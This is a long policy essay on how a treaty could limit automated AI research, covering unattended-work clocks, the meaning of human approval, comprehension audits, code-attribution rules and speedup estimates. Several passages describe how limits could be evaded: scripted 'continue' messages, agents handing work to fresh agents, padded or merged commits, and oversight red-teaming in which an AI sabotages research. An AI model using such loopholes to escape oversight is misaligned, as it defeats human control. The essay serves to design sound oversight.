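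If the international body used the controlled category to allow an experiment under monitoring when people run it but ban it when agents do, it would need a way to tell whether people or agents are running it, which is the problem the ban was supposed to avoid. Enforcement could raise the same problem. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people, so inspectors may want to treat the two differently even where the ban doesn't.

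A content ban also requires a difficult definition. The AI Futures Project thinks most research will mix safety with capabilities, and that a regulator who knows less than the company will struggle to separate them. Its 25% safety allocation is meant to avoid this problem. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, and a company that used the allocation to make its models more capable would be spending it on research that its competitors could copy.

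Limits on unattended work separate people from agents, but the treaty has to define what counts as attending. Suppose an agent may work alone for four hours. After three hours and fifty minutes, an employee glances at the screen and types "continue". If that restarts the four-hour limit, six or seven such messages a day will keep the agent running indefinitely, and a simple script could send them. If it doesn't, the treaty has to specify how much a person must read or decide, which is close to the problem of decision attribution.

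The clock is harder to define when agents can start other agents. If every new agent gets a fresh four hours, an agent can hand its unfinished work to a new one just before its time runs out, and the project never has to stop. The clock would have to start when a person last took part in the work and keep running as agents hand it on.

Choussat and Khoja could best reply that their inspectors would see far more than a log entry. With access to screens and keystrokes, an inspector could distinguish an employee who spent an hour reading the results from one who typed a single word. The time limit would also be only one of several restrictions. Stopping agents from starting training runs doesn't require timing their work, and neither does a cap on internal inference, which would limit total agent work even if employees approved everything without looking. This is a strong argument for using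 the limits together. It also means that the time limit, which is aimed most directly at keeping people involved, depends most on an inspector's judgement.

A lag or waiting period avoids the clock problem because it applies whether or not a human is involved. Unlike a content ban, it also leaves people free to do any research they like without the new model. An auditor has to decide whether the model was conducting or assisting AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks is feasible "with some iteration". This is probably easier than tracing authorship, because the auditor can start from the model's own sessions, where the evidence is, instead of working backwards from finished code.

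Some of those decisions would still be difficult. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, a researcher can use the new model to study why the current one misbehaves, and what they learn may also make the next model more capable. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring from the lag, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy for companies to exploit. Companies might also dispute which models count as new. Amodei's version applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its model in many small steps could argue that no single step was significant. The AI Futures Project's lag leaves less room for this because it depends on when a model finished training.

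## Whether human approval makes an agent's work human

A rule that keeps people involved in AI research has to specify what those people must do. Scientists from China and the West proposed an early version in March 2024, at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that an AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and ...". The rule also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it would apply to an agent that helps to build its company's next model.

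The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. They presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This support makes the wording a natural starting point for a treaty, but the statement does not define "approval" or "assistance".

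Avoiding the red line requires both human approval and human assistance, so approval alone isn't enough. In example 3, the person approved the agent's 400 lines but contributed nothing to them, so the change would cross the red line if it improved the company's models. Example 5 depends on what counts as assistance. Typing one line is literally assistance, and so is paying for the computers. A stricter reading would require something the agent couldn't have supplied, such as the idea for the experiment, and example 5 wouldn't meet that requirement either. That reading also becomes harder to satisfy as agents improve, because they need less from people.

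The words "be able to" also matter. Because of them, a company would cross the line if its agents could start a training run on their own, even if they always asked first. An inspector could check this from the agents' permissions.

A year later, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reported on a workshop of 20 experts and found the criteria for meaningful approval still unclear. The paper doesn't define meaningful approval, but it recommends that developers understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems by the time agents automate most of the work. It sets that threshold at the point where a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers.

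### Responsibility and authorship

The argument for treating approved work as human is that organizations assign responsibility through approval. A manager who signs a report is responsible for it no matter who drafted it, and the Linux kernel's sign-off rule works the same way. Every change then has an owner, and no one has to reconstruct how it was made. Holding people accountable may also improve the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

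The opposing view is that a person who approves something they don't understand has added nothing to it. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, and blind approval involves neither. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless". They also mention Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control.

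These positions can be reconciled because a person can be responsible for work they didn't do. Bodkin and colleagues hold people accountable for everything they accept from an agent, and then test whether those people understand it. Enforcing a treaty that limits automated research requires knowing who did the work. If human approval made work human, a company whose agents did everything could report no agent work, as long as a person approved each piece.

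Even if the person in example 3 studied the 400 lines until they could explain all of them, the agent would still have done the work, though people would have more control over the research. Requiring people to understand everything would slow research only if they couldn't keep up with their agents. Anthropic expects that they may not keep up, and predicts, in a passage Bodkin and colleagues quote, that human review could become the bottleneck to AI development.

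### How closely people review

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in 2,135 open-source codebases from 224 organizations that do AI work. They compared pull requests from the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with those from October 2025 to June 2026, counting the comments human reviewers left on specific lines of code. They excluded authors' comments on their own work.

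The table shows comments per thousand changed lines in merged pull requests that a person had reviewed. The 42 "high-volume accounts" use automation to submit pull requests and each merged at least 300 in one quarter.

| Type of pull request | January–March 2024 | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 3.96 | 2.86 | 1.82 |
| Detected AI use | None detected | 2.19 | 1.44 |
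| High-volume accounts | 1.35–2.23 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, even in pull requests where the researchers detected no AI. Some of those pull requests probably contained AI-written code, since the detection relied on labels, agent accounts and branch names. The share of pull requests that received any human review barely changed, staying close to 80% for those without detected AI. The share was usually lower for those with detected AI (71% in June 2026), but weighting projects by their number of regular contributors removes this gap.

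Most of the fall comes from larger changes. The average reviewed pull request without detected AI grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600, while the number of comments on each one fell by only about a quarter, from roughly 1.45 to 1.1. Pull requests with detected AI also received about 1.1 comments each. Reviewers seem to give each pull request slightly less attention than before, even though pull requests have become much larger, so people probably understand less of the code.

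Pull requests from high-volume accounts receive the least attention from reviewers. By June 2026, people reviewed only 20% of these accounts' merged pull requests, compared with about half in early 2024. But the June figure was 44% in a fixed set of active projects, so much of the decline comes from changes in which projects were sampled. Bodkin and colleagues chose these accounts by volume and didn't check whether they used AI. The comment rate on their pull requests was already low before coding agents became common, perhaps because reviewers have long accepted routine automated updates with little scrutiny.

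Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read every line and have nothing to say. Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-authored pull requests. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests, and 64.9% said they initially trusted the AI-authored ones less. When they couldn't verify part of a change in time, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored pull request until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one.

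The respondents also said they relied more on their own judgement when reviewing AI-authored changes. For these changes, 55.2% said they usually approved once they could reason through all the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-authored changes. Fewer treated good test coverage as enough (23.8% compared with 41.0%). Unclear ownership was twice as likely to make them pause a review when the change was AI-authored. These answers describe a demanding form of approval, but people tend to describe their own habits favourably, and the comment counts show no extra scrutiny of AI-written code. The survey also can't show how people behave at an AI company with thousands of changes to merge.

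Some staff at those companies say openly that they no longer read the code. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who has worked on AI for over fifteen years, wrote in a *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues also quote roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who says staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another's output. According to roon, people still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and they realize they have no idea what they have been doing. These are only three people, and Selsam was arguing that AI is dangerous, but all three had reasons to present their own work as careful.

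### What people understand of the code they accept

The best experimental evidence comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write a complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library.

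The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper's figures give a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill an approver needs most. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

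How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four programmers who had it write everything and pasted in the answers averaged 39%. Two others who also had it write the code, but then asked questions until they understood it, averaged 86%. Both groups would have approved and submitted AI-written code, so approval alone wouldn't have distinguished them. The groups were tiny, though, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the two who asked questions may already have been better programmers.

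The experiment also tested people learning something new with GPT-4o, now an old model. An experienced researcher may understand an agent's code at a glance because they know the system around it. But Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be worse with agents, because agents require less thought from the person instructing them.

An earlier experiment tested whether people repair code better when they know an AI wrote it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, asked 28 participants, mostly students, to check and repair faulty code written by GitHub Copilot, and told only half of them its source. Of the other 14, 11 never realized that an AI had written it. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the faults and the uninformed group 44.6%.

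Later evidence casts doubt on the benefit of telling approvers that an agent wrote a change. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers reviewed proposed code changes labeled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect on which changes the developers accepted, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. If that holds in practice, labels may help less than giving approvers smaller and simpler changes.

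### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research, much as examiners question a student about a thesis. Nobody has yet tried one at an AI company. The audit would work as follows:

1. **Preparation.** Auditors spend about two weeks learning how the company works. They then follow its code changes, experiments, computing use and planned releases.
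2. **Selection.** The auditors choose a contribution because it is important or new, because there are signs that nobody read it, or at random. They study its code, design and results before telling the team.
3. **Notice.** The company decides who will attend, but the auditors can insist on anyone who played a material part. The meeting follows soon enough that the team can't learn the material from scratch.
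4. **Questioning.** For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what it built, why, and how it can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.
5. **Grading.** The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, and the team can appeal to a review board.

Purpose and effect define a contribution, so its size and the way people or agents produced it don't matter. The one-line change in Example 5 could qualify if the new setting changed how the company trains its models, but the 600 lines in Example 4 probably wouldn't. Splitting or squashing commits wouldn't change whether work qualifies.

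The standard sets three levels of understanding for the team. The team needs to understand deeply the design, how the code behaves and the process, including why it made its main research decisions. It needs to know the findings and the analysis of the results well. It needs only a limited understanding of what happens inside the model, because nobody in the industry can fully explain that. Someone on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but no one person has to know everything.

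In example 5, the researcher would have to explain which experiments the agent ran, why those were the right ones and how the agent compared the results, but not why the new setting suits the model. A researcher who had only copied the number would fail.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases. In the first, a team has built a tool that runs many training experiments and passes the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and the team reviewed every pull request. The team leader explains the design well but wrongly says the tool ignores runs that stop early. It fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails because nobody knows whether this has happened.

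In the second case, an engineer repeats a test after getting an odd result and reports only the second run. The engineer can't justify leaving out the first run, but understands the work and can discuss the mistake. The team passes because the audit tests whether people understand their research, not whether the research is good.

After a failure, the company must pause development of the contribution and the release of anything that depends on it, even internally, until the team shows it has filled the gap. These restrictions stay in place during an appeal. If one part of the company fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no punishment, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does.

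### Objections to requiring understanding

Audits take a lot of expert time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus about 150 hours from the company's staff. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, not counting the auditors' training. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but it may be harder to find auditors who are expert enough and don't depend on the company for work.

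Auditors can therefore examine only a sample. If teams would fail an audit on 25% of contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. A small sample can reveal a widespread problem but can't measure it precisely. If two of 22 random audits failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 29%. Sampling also leaves the other contributions unclassified, so it suits a rule about how a company works much better than a count of human and agent changes.

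People may also cheat. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%. An in-person auditor should limit cheating better than an on-screen warning, particularly by asking unexpected follow-up questions.

A more basic objection is that people have always approved code they didn't fully understand. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 52.6% of practitioners said they checked difficult logic in human-written changes partly by trusting the author's reasoning. Almost 20% said they would usually approve such a change with a note about any part they couldn't verify. Programmers also rely on compilers without reading the machine code they produce. Chan and colleagues compare AI research tools to high-level programming languages, which let people build more complex software that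 still behaves roughly as they intend. It would be unfair to demand more from someone who approves an agent's code than from someone who approves a colleague's.

The best reply is that when a colleague writes the code, at least one person has usually understood it. The reviewer can ask that person what they meant, even a year later when something breaks. With an agent's code, the approver may be the only person who ever looks at it. The comparison with compilers is also weaker than it seems, because a compiler follows fixed rules and rarely makes a mistake, while an agent chooses between methods and may misunderstand the request.

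Comprehension audits address much of the objection by requiring the team as a whole to understand the work. They would apply the same standard to work that people wrote by hand, so a company couldn't complain that they single out agents. Some old human-written systems would probably fail because their authors left years ago. Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the people who still build on an important system about two months to relearn it after an expert leaves.

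### Four standards of approval

A treaty that gave any weight to human approval would have to specify how much approval it requires. The table lists four possible standards, from weakest to strictest.

| Standard | What the approver must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked approve | Accept the change | Account name and time |
| Read | Look through the whole change first | Viewing times, screen recordings, comments |
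| Could explain | Understand what it does and why | Audit report, recording of the meeting |
| Could have rejected on the merits | Be able to recognize a serious fault and stop the change | Past rejections with reasons, tests with planted faults |

Companies already record clicks, so the first standard would be easy to check. But a script can click too, and example 3 would pass even if the approver never opened the file.

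Reading is harder to prove than approval. Someone who approves 400 lines ten seconds after opening them can't have read them properly, but a file may also stay open for an hour while the person is away from their desk. Tang and colleagues used an eye tracker to find out what their participants were looking at, but few companies would accept one in an office. Someone can also read every line without following the logic.

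An audit gives much better evidence that a person could explain the change, but only for the contributions in the sample. It also takes place some time after the approval, so Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to look for notes and records from that time and to ask people to say when an answer depends on something they learned later.

A person needs good judgement as well as understanding to reject a change on its merits. The engineer who repeated the test could explain the work but still accepted a weak result. The person also needs the power to stop the change. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from an effective gate, which blocks the work. An inspector could test the gate by rejecting a harmless change and checking that it stays out of the shared code.

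Past rejections are useful evidence of judgement, particularly if the reasons are specific. A company that has never rejected an agent's change may have excellent agents or inattentive staff. To find out which, an inspector could add a few faulty changes to the queue, count how many the approvers reject, and remove the rest before they do any harm. Chan and colleagues propose a similar exercise, oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI to sabotage its research and checks whether its safeguards detect the sabotage. The pass mark should be realistic, since even Tang and colleagues' informed participants, who knew they were looking for faults, fixed fewer than 60% of them. A fair benchmark would be the share of faults that the same approvers catch in their colleagues' code.

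## Whether the choice of unit changes what is restricted

A standard of approval governs how people accept an agent's work. A treaty that limits how much work agents do also has to count that work, and the result depends heavily on what it counts. The AI share of the five example changes ranges from 40% to 91% depending on the rule, and two rules that give the same share can cover different changes.

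### The five changes under five rules

The table uses two rules for lines, two for commits and one for decisions. Autocomplete counts as AI, and each example is in a single commit. When deciding whether AI wrote most of a commit, each line is credited to its last editor. Under the decision rule, a change belongs to the AI if an agent both chose the approach and interpreted the results.

| Example | AI lines, last editor | AI lines, first origin | Commit with any AI content | Commit with mostly AI lines | Decisions |
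|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autocomplete, 40 lines | 12 | 12 | AI | Person | Person |
| 2. Edited draft, 230 lines | 150 | 200 | AI | AI | Person |
| 3. Approved unchanged, 400 lines | 400 | 400 | AI | AI | AI |
| 4. Agent reformats human code, 600 lines | 600 | 0 | AI | AI | Person |
| 5. Typed training setting, 1 line | 0 | 0 | Person | Person | AI |
| AI share of the total | 91% | 48% | 80% | 60% | 40% |

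In example 1, the 12 accepted suggestions meet the "any" threshold but not the "mostly" threshold. The researcher made all the research decisions.

In example 2, both line rules attribute most of the commit to AI, so both commit rules assign the whole commit to AI. The decision rule assigns it to the researcher, who designed the change and judged the result.

Example 3 is the only change on which all five rules agree, since none of them gives any weight to the person's approval.

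The agent in example 4 was the last to edit all 600 lines but originally wrote none of them. Both commit rules go by the last editor here, so they assign the commit to AI. The decision rule assigns it to the person who ordered the renaming, because the agent only did the renaming and checked that the program still worked.

Only the decision rule assigns example 5 to AI, because the person typed the line.

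If the treaty covered agents but not autocomplete, the five shares would be 90%, 47%, 60%, 60% and 40%. The two commit rules would then agree, because they differed only on example 1.

A limit restricts whatever a company has to give up to comply with it. Suppose a treaty capped the AI share of lines at 50%, using the last-editor rule. Giving up example 4 would reduce the company's share from 91% to 84%, and giving up example 3 as well would reduce it to 60%. It would also have to give up example 2, but it could keep example 5, the agent's most important piece of research. Under the first-origin rule, the company would already comply.

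Two definitions can also restrict different code even when their AI shares are equal. If the "mostly" threshold used first origin instead of last editor, its AI share would be 40%, the same as the decision rule's. But it would cover examples 2 and 3, while the decision rule covers examples 3 and 5.

### Amdahl's law and the speed of research

If the aim is to slow AI progress, the share should rise when AI makes research faster and fall when it doesn't. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. Let p be the share of working time that people used to spend on the tasks AI now speeds up, and let s be how many times faster those tasks become. A job that used to take one day now takes (1 − p) days for the unchanged part and p/s days for the rest, so the overall speedup is:

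1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, a one-day job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 days, a speedup of about 3.6 times. If it makes 90% of the work ten times faster, the speedup is about 5.3 times. Even if AI did its part instantly, the unchanged part would limit the speedup to 5 times in the first case and 10 times in the second.

Anthropic has already run into this effect. As its engineers produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, and its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

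Anthropic's 80% share of AI-written lines describes the code people have after AI helped, while p is a share of the time they spent before AI helped. Using 80% as p to conclude that research is 3.6 times faster is therefore a mistake. If people spent half their time coding and AI sped up nothing else, p would be 0.5 even if agents wrote every line, and the speedup could never exceed 2 times. The line share also doesn't measure s. An agent that wrote all the code at human speed would have a 100% share but save no time unless people did something else in the meantime.

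The number of lines is also a poor guide to how long work takes. If a person would need half a day to rename everything in example 4 and two weeks to find the training setting in example 5, then example 4 has 600 times as many lines as example 5 but saves a twentieth as much time.

AI's share of code also levels off just when the speedup may matter most. Suppose people at a company keep typing the same amount of code while agents add more. AI's share is 60% when total output reaches 2.5 times its old level, 88% at 8 times, and 94% at 16 times. The last doubling of output adds only six percentage points, so a regulator watching the share could easily think little had changed.

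Even a correct value of p would leave out delays that don't involve people's working time. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that a training run can take three months or more, and that researchers also need computing power for their experiments. They add that progress tends to require more research effort as people use up the easy ideas.

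### What Anthropic's speedup figures measure

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per person per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Some of the code is also for work that nobody would have done before, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup.

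In March 2026, the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its best model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This is slightly unfair to compare with the eightfold rise in lines, which continued after the poll. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, puts the increase for the first quarter of 2026 at 5.8 times.

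Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, and there is good reason to discount such estimates. Kwa mentions an earlier METR study in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group METR examined, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result.

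Kwa also estimated how much more research an eightfold increase in code implies. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's total output is multiplied by M^β, where M is the factor by which code increases and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output is multiplied by √8, or about 2.8.

This is higher than Amdahl's law would give. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the law gives an overall speedup of only 1.8 times. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, whereas Kwa's model lets researchers substitute code, which is now faster to write, for other work, for example by running a quick test instead of thinking for an hour. With a fixed mix, code output could at most double, so an eightfold rise means either that the mix has changed or that much of the extra code has little value.

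The second possibility is serious. In METR's study, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same function, the eightfold rise becomes 4.4-fold, and a more detailed version of Kwa's model gives a gain in research output of about 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

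METR's November 2026 assessment instead measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that its models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

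The main evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that would mean AI added about 80% of the old pace and other causes added about 20%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't one of those other causes.

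Anthropic's merged lines rose eightfold, its self-estimated output fourfold and its pace of progress roughly twofold. These figures are compatible because coding is only part of a researcher's job, and researchers also need computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output speeds up research overall by a factor of about 1.8. This is close to METR's estimate, but the formula rests on so many assumptions that the match could be luck. Treating merged lines as a measure of progress would still overstate it by a factor of about four.

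The assessment also raises a problem for the decision rule. Bot Mutiny notes that METR reports AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. According to Anthropic's own figures, Claude led only about a quarter of the research and development in August. The pace of progress therefore seems to have doubled while people still led most of the work, so a limit on agents' decisions might not have prevented most of that acceleration.

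### One approver and many agents

The other aim of a restriction is to keep people in control. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes each week, 800 of them written by agents, and 20 people each spend 20 hours a week reviewing all 1,000. Each reviewer handles 50 changes, with 24 minutes for each. The company then moves 19 reviewers to other work. The remaining person approves all 1,000 changes in 20 hours a week, with 72 seconds for each.

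The agents' share of commits is 80% in both cases, and their share of lines is also unchanged. The decision rule would also give the same result if the agents were already choosing their own methods. But the number of changes per reviewer has risen from 50 to 1,000, and a company could easily calculate this number from its approval records.

Real companies may be moving in this direction. In a post that Bodkin and colleagues quote, Boris Cherny describes the stage Anthropic is working toward, in which hundreds to thousands of agents run while people "monitor by exception". AI can take over some of the checking. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But a company that cut human review because it had such a tool would report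 the same agent share as before.

Control can improve even as the agent share rises. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by freeing researchers from routine coding, which gives them more time for checking. A company whose agent share rose from 50% to 90% might therefore have more or less control than before, and a regulator would have to examine how the company reviews its work to find out.

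### How companies would respond to each rule

Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, so its engineers have had little reason to distort the count. A legal limit would give companies a reason to distort it, because they would look for the cheapest way to comply.

Under the last-editor rule, the easiest way for a company to stay within its limit is to have people make token edits to agents' lines. This takes up employees' time and adds nothing to their understanding. The rule would also discourage useful maintenance, because a company near its limit would hesitate to let an agent tidy human code. The first-origin rule avoids both problems but rewards a company for having its agents rewrite old human files when a new file would be better.

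Any measure based on lines also depends on how verbose the agents' code is. If agents write 80 of every 100 lines and the company tells them to do the same work in 40, their share falls to 40 of 60 lines, or 67%. The shorter code may well be better, and an inspector would have little reason to object to it, but the company would have lowered the agents' share without reducing automation.

Counting commits encourages companies to put agents' work into fewer, larger commits, which could make the count misleading. It could also do harm. Bodkin and colleagues found that in open-source projects, each line got much less attention as pull requests grew. If the same thing happened inside AI companies, a rule meant to restrict agents would make their work harder to oversee. A "mostly" threshold also gives companies a reason to pad agents' commits with unrelated human code.

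Counting decisions gives a company a reason to have people formally choose whatever its agents recommend. This is still somewhat better than a token edit, since the person at least sees the recommendation. It may also be riskier for the company than combining commits, which is normal practice and leaves nothing to report. Misrepresenting who designed its experiments would require many employees to go along with it, and any of them could tell an inspector.

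These incentives would be weaker if the penalty were small or if companies didn't know exactly where the limit was. But companies must know what a treaty allows, so the limit can't be secret.

### Concrete rules and the risk behind them

AI researchers surveyed in 2026 by Field, Douglas and Krueger were skeptical that anyone could define effective red lines for the automation of AI research, Bodkin and colleagues report. Of the 25 researchers surveyed, 14 ranked this automation as a serious or primary risk. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion, in which AI itself dramatically accelerates AI progress.

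Twenty-five people are too few to represent the field, but the five examples support this worry. "AI wrote more than half of the lines" is a concrete test, but the reformatting in example 4 meets it and the research in example 5 doesn't. "An agent did research that matters" classifies both examples correctly, but two inspectors could easily disagree about what matters.

A limit based on the pace of progress would track the risk more closely, and applying it would not require knowing who wrote the code. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold of this kind in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets it if capabilities are advancing, or it expects them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if the acceleration is plausibly due to AI.

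The drawback is that people can disagree about whether a company has reached the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR had access to the company's private data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July 2026 models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, a less favorable reading than Anthropic's. A few days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. If a company and its evaluator can disagree over the same evidence, rival governments would probably disagree more.

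Measuring the pace also takes time. METR needed eleven weeks to assess one company that had agreed to cooperate, and it was comparing a year of progress with the period before. An acceleration has already happened by the time it can be measured clearly.

### Using a crude share as a trigger

The best case for counting lines or commits is that a regulator could use the result to decide where to look more closely. A share that would be unfair as a limit may be good enough for this, because a mistake leads to an unnecessary inspection instead of a ban on useful work. A company can also easily calculate it every week. Chan and colleagues say that no single measure tracks automation perfectly, but several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. A jump in the agents' share would be more worrying if the number of changes per reviewer rose too.

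Anthropic's history offers some support for this. AI wrote very little of the company's code at the start of 2025, but Kwa thinks AI was writing most of it by the last quarter, when output per person reached 2.5 times its old level. METR's period of faster progress begins in October 2025. An inspection triggered when AI's share reached 50% would therefore have started at about the right time. But this is only one company, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the late-2025 acceleration.

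A trigger at a 50% share would be of little use now. Anthropic and Google both report shares of 75% or more, so it would always apply to them, whether or not they were speeding up. Lines merged per person would be a better trigger because they have no upper limit. They more than tripled at Anthropic between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while the share had little room left to rise.

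A company might still manipulate its figures to avoid an inspection, but it would have less to gain than it would from evading a cap. The more serious weakness is that a low figure is poor evidence that nothing is happening. A small team could use agents to run thousands of experiments and change only a few lines of code, as in example 5. A regulator would therefore also need to inspect some companies that never set off the trigger.

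## How a treaty could word the definition

Whether a treaty uses the share of AI-written code as a limit or only as a reason to inspect, someone has to put the definition into words. Staff at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, have suggested four tests for wording of this kind. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, were advising California on which AI models a law should cover, but the tests also suit a treaty on code:

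- **Risk-tracking:** how closely the thing the rule measures is correlated with the risk.
- **Resilience to circumvention:** how hard it is to game the rule or avoid it.
- **Clarity:** how confidently a company can predict whether the rule applies to it.
- **Flexibility:** whether the definition stays accurate over time or is easy to update.

A treaty needs a fifth test, because the inspector may work for a rival government. The inspector must be able to apply the definition using records the company already holds or that the treaty requires it to keep.

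Few definitions pass every test. Arnold and Bernardo favor using the computing power spent on training to decide which models a law covers, because this measure is clear and hard to get around. But they accept that it tracks risk less closely than a direct test of a model's abilities, and that any fixed number will go out of date. They recommend regular reviews, a named body that can update the rule, and a purpose clause, which limits how far an update can stretch the law by stating what it is for.

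### Lessons from arms control

Arms control negotiators have sometimes chosen a definition they could check over an accurate one. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons from 2011 to February 2026, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. The treaty counted the warheads actually mounted on missiles, and inspectors could look at a missile to confirm the number. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it carried.

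The rule counted each bomber as one warhead. A B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the count could be wrong by a factor of 20. But neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so counting the weapons on board would usually have given zero. Both sides could accept the inaccurate number, and inspectors only had to count planes.

A treaty on AI research could do the same by counting every commit with any agent content as one agent commit. But a bomber is expensive, easy to see and impossible to divide, while a company can split one commit into ten in seconds. Errors would also matter more, because the rule would give the renaming in example 4 the same weight as a new training method. A counting rule for AI research therefore needs a unit that is hard to split or hide. Chip-hours meet this need better than commits, although they don't show whether a person or an agent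 was in charge.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The definition covers chemicals that aren't on any of the convention's lists. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was therefore already an illegal weapon before the member countries added such agents to the list of most tightly controlled chemicals the following year.

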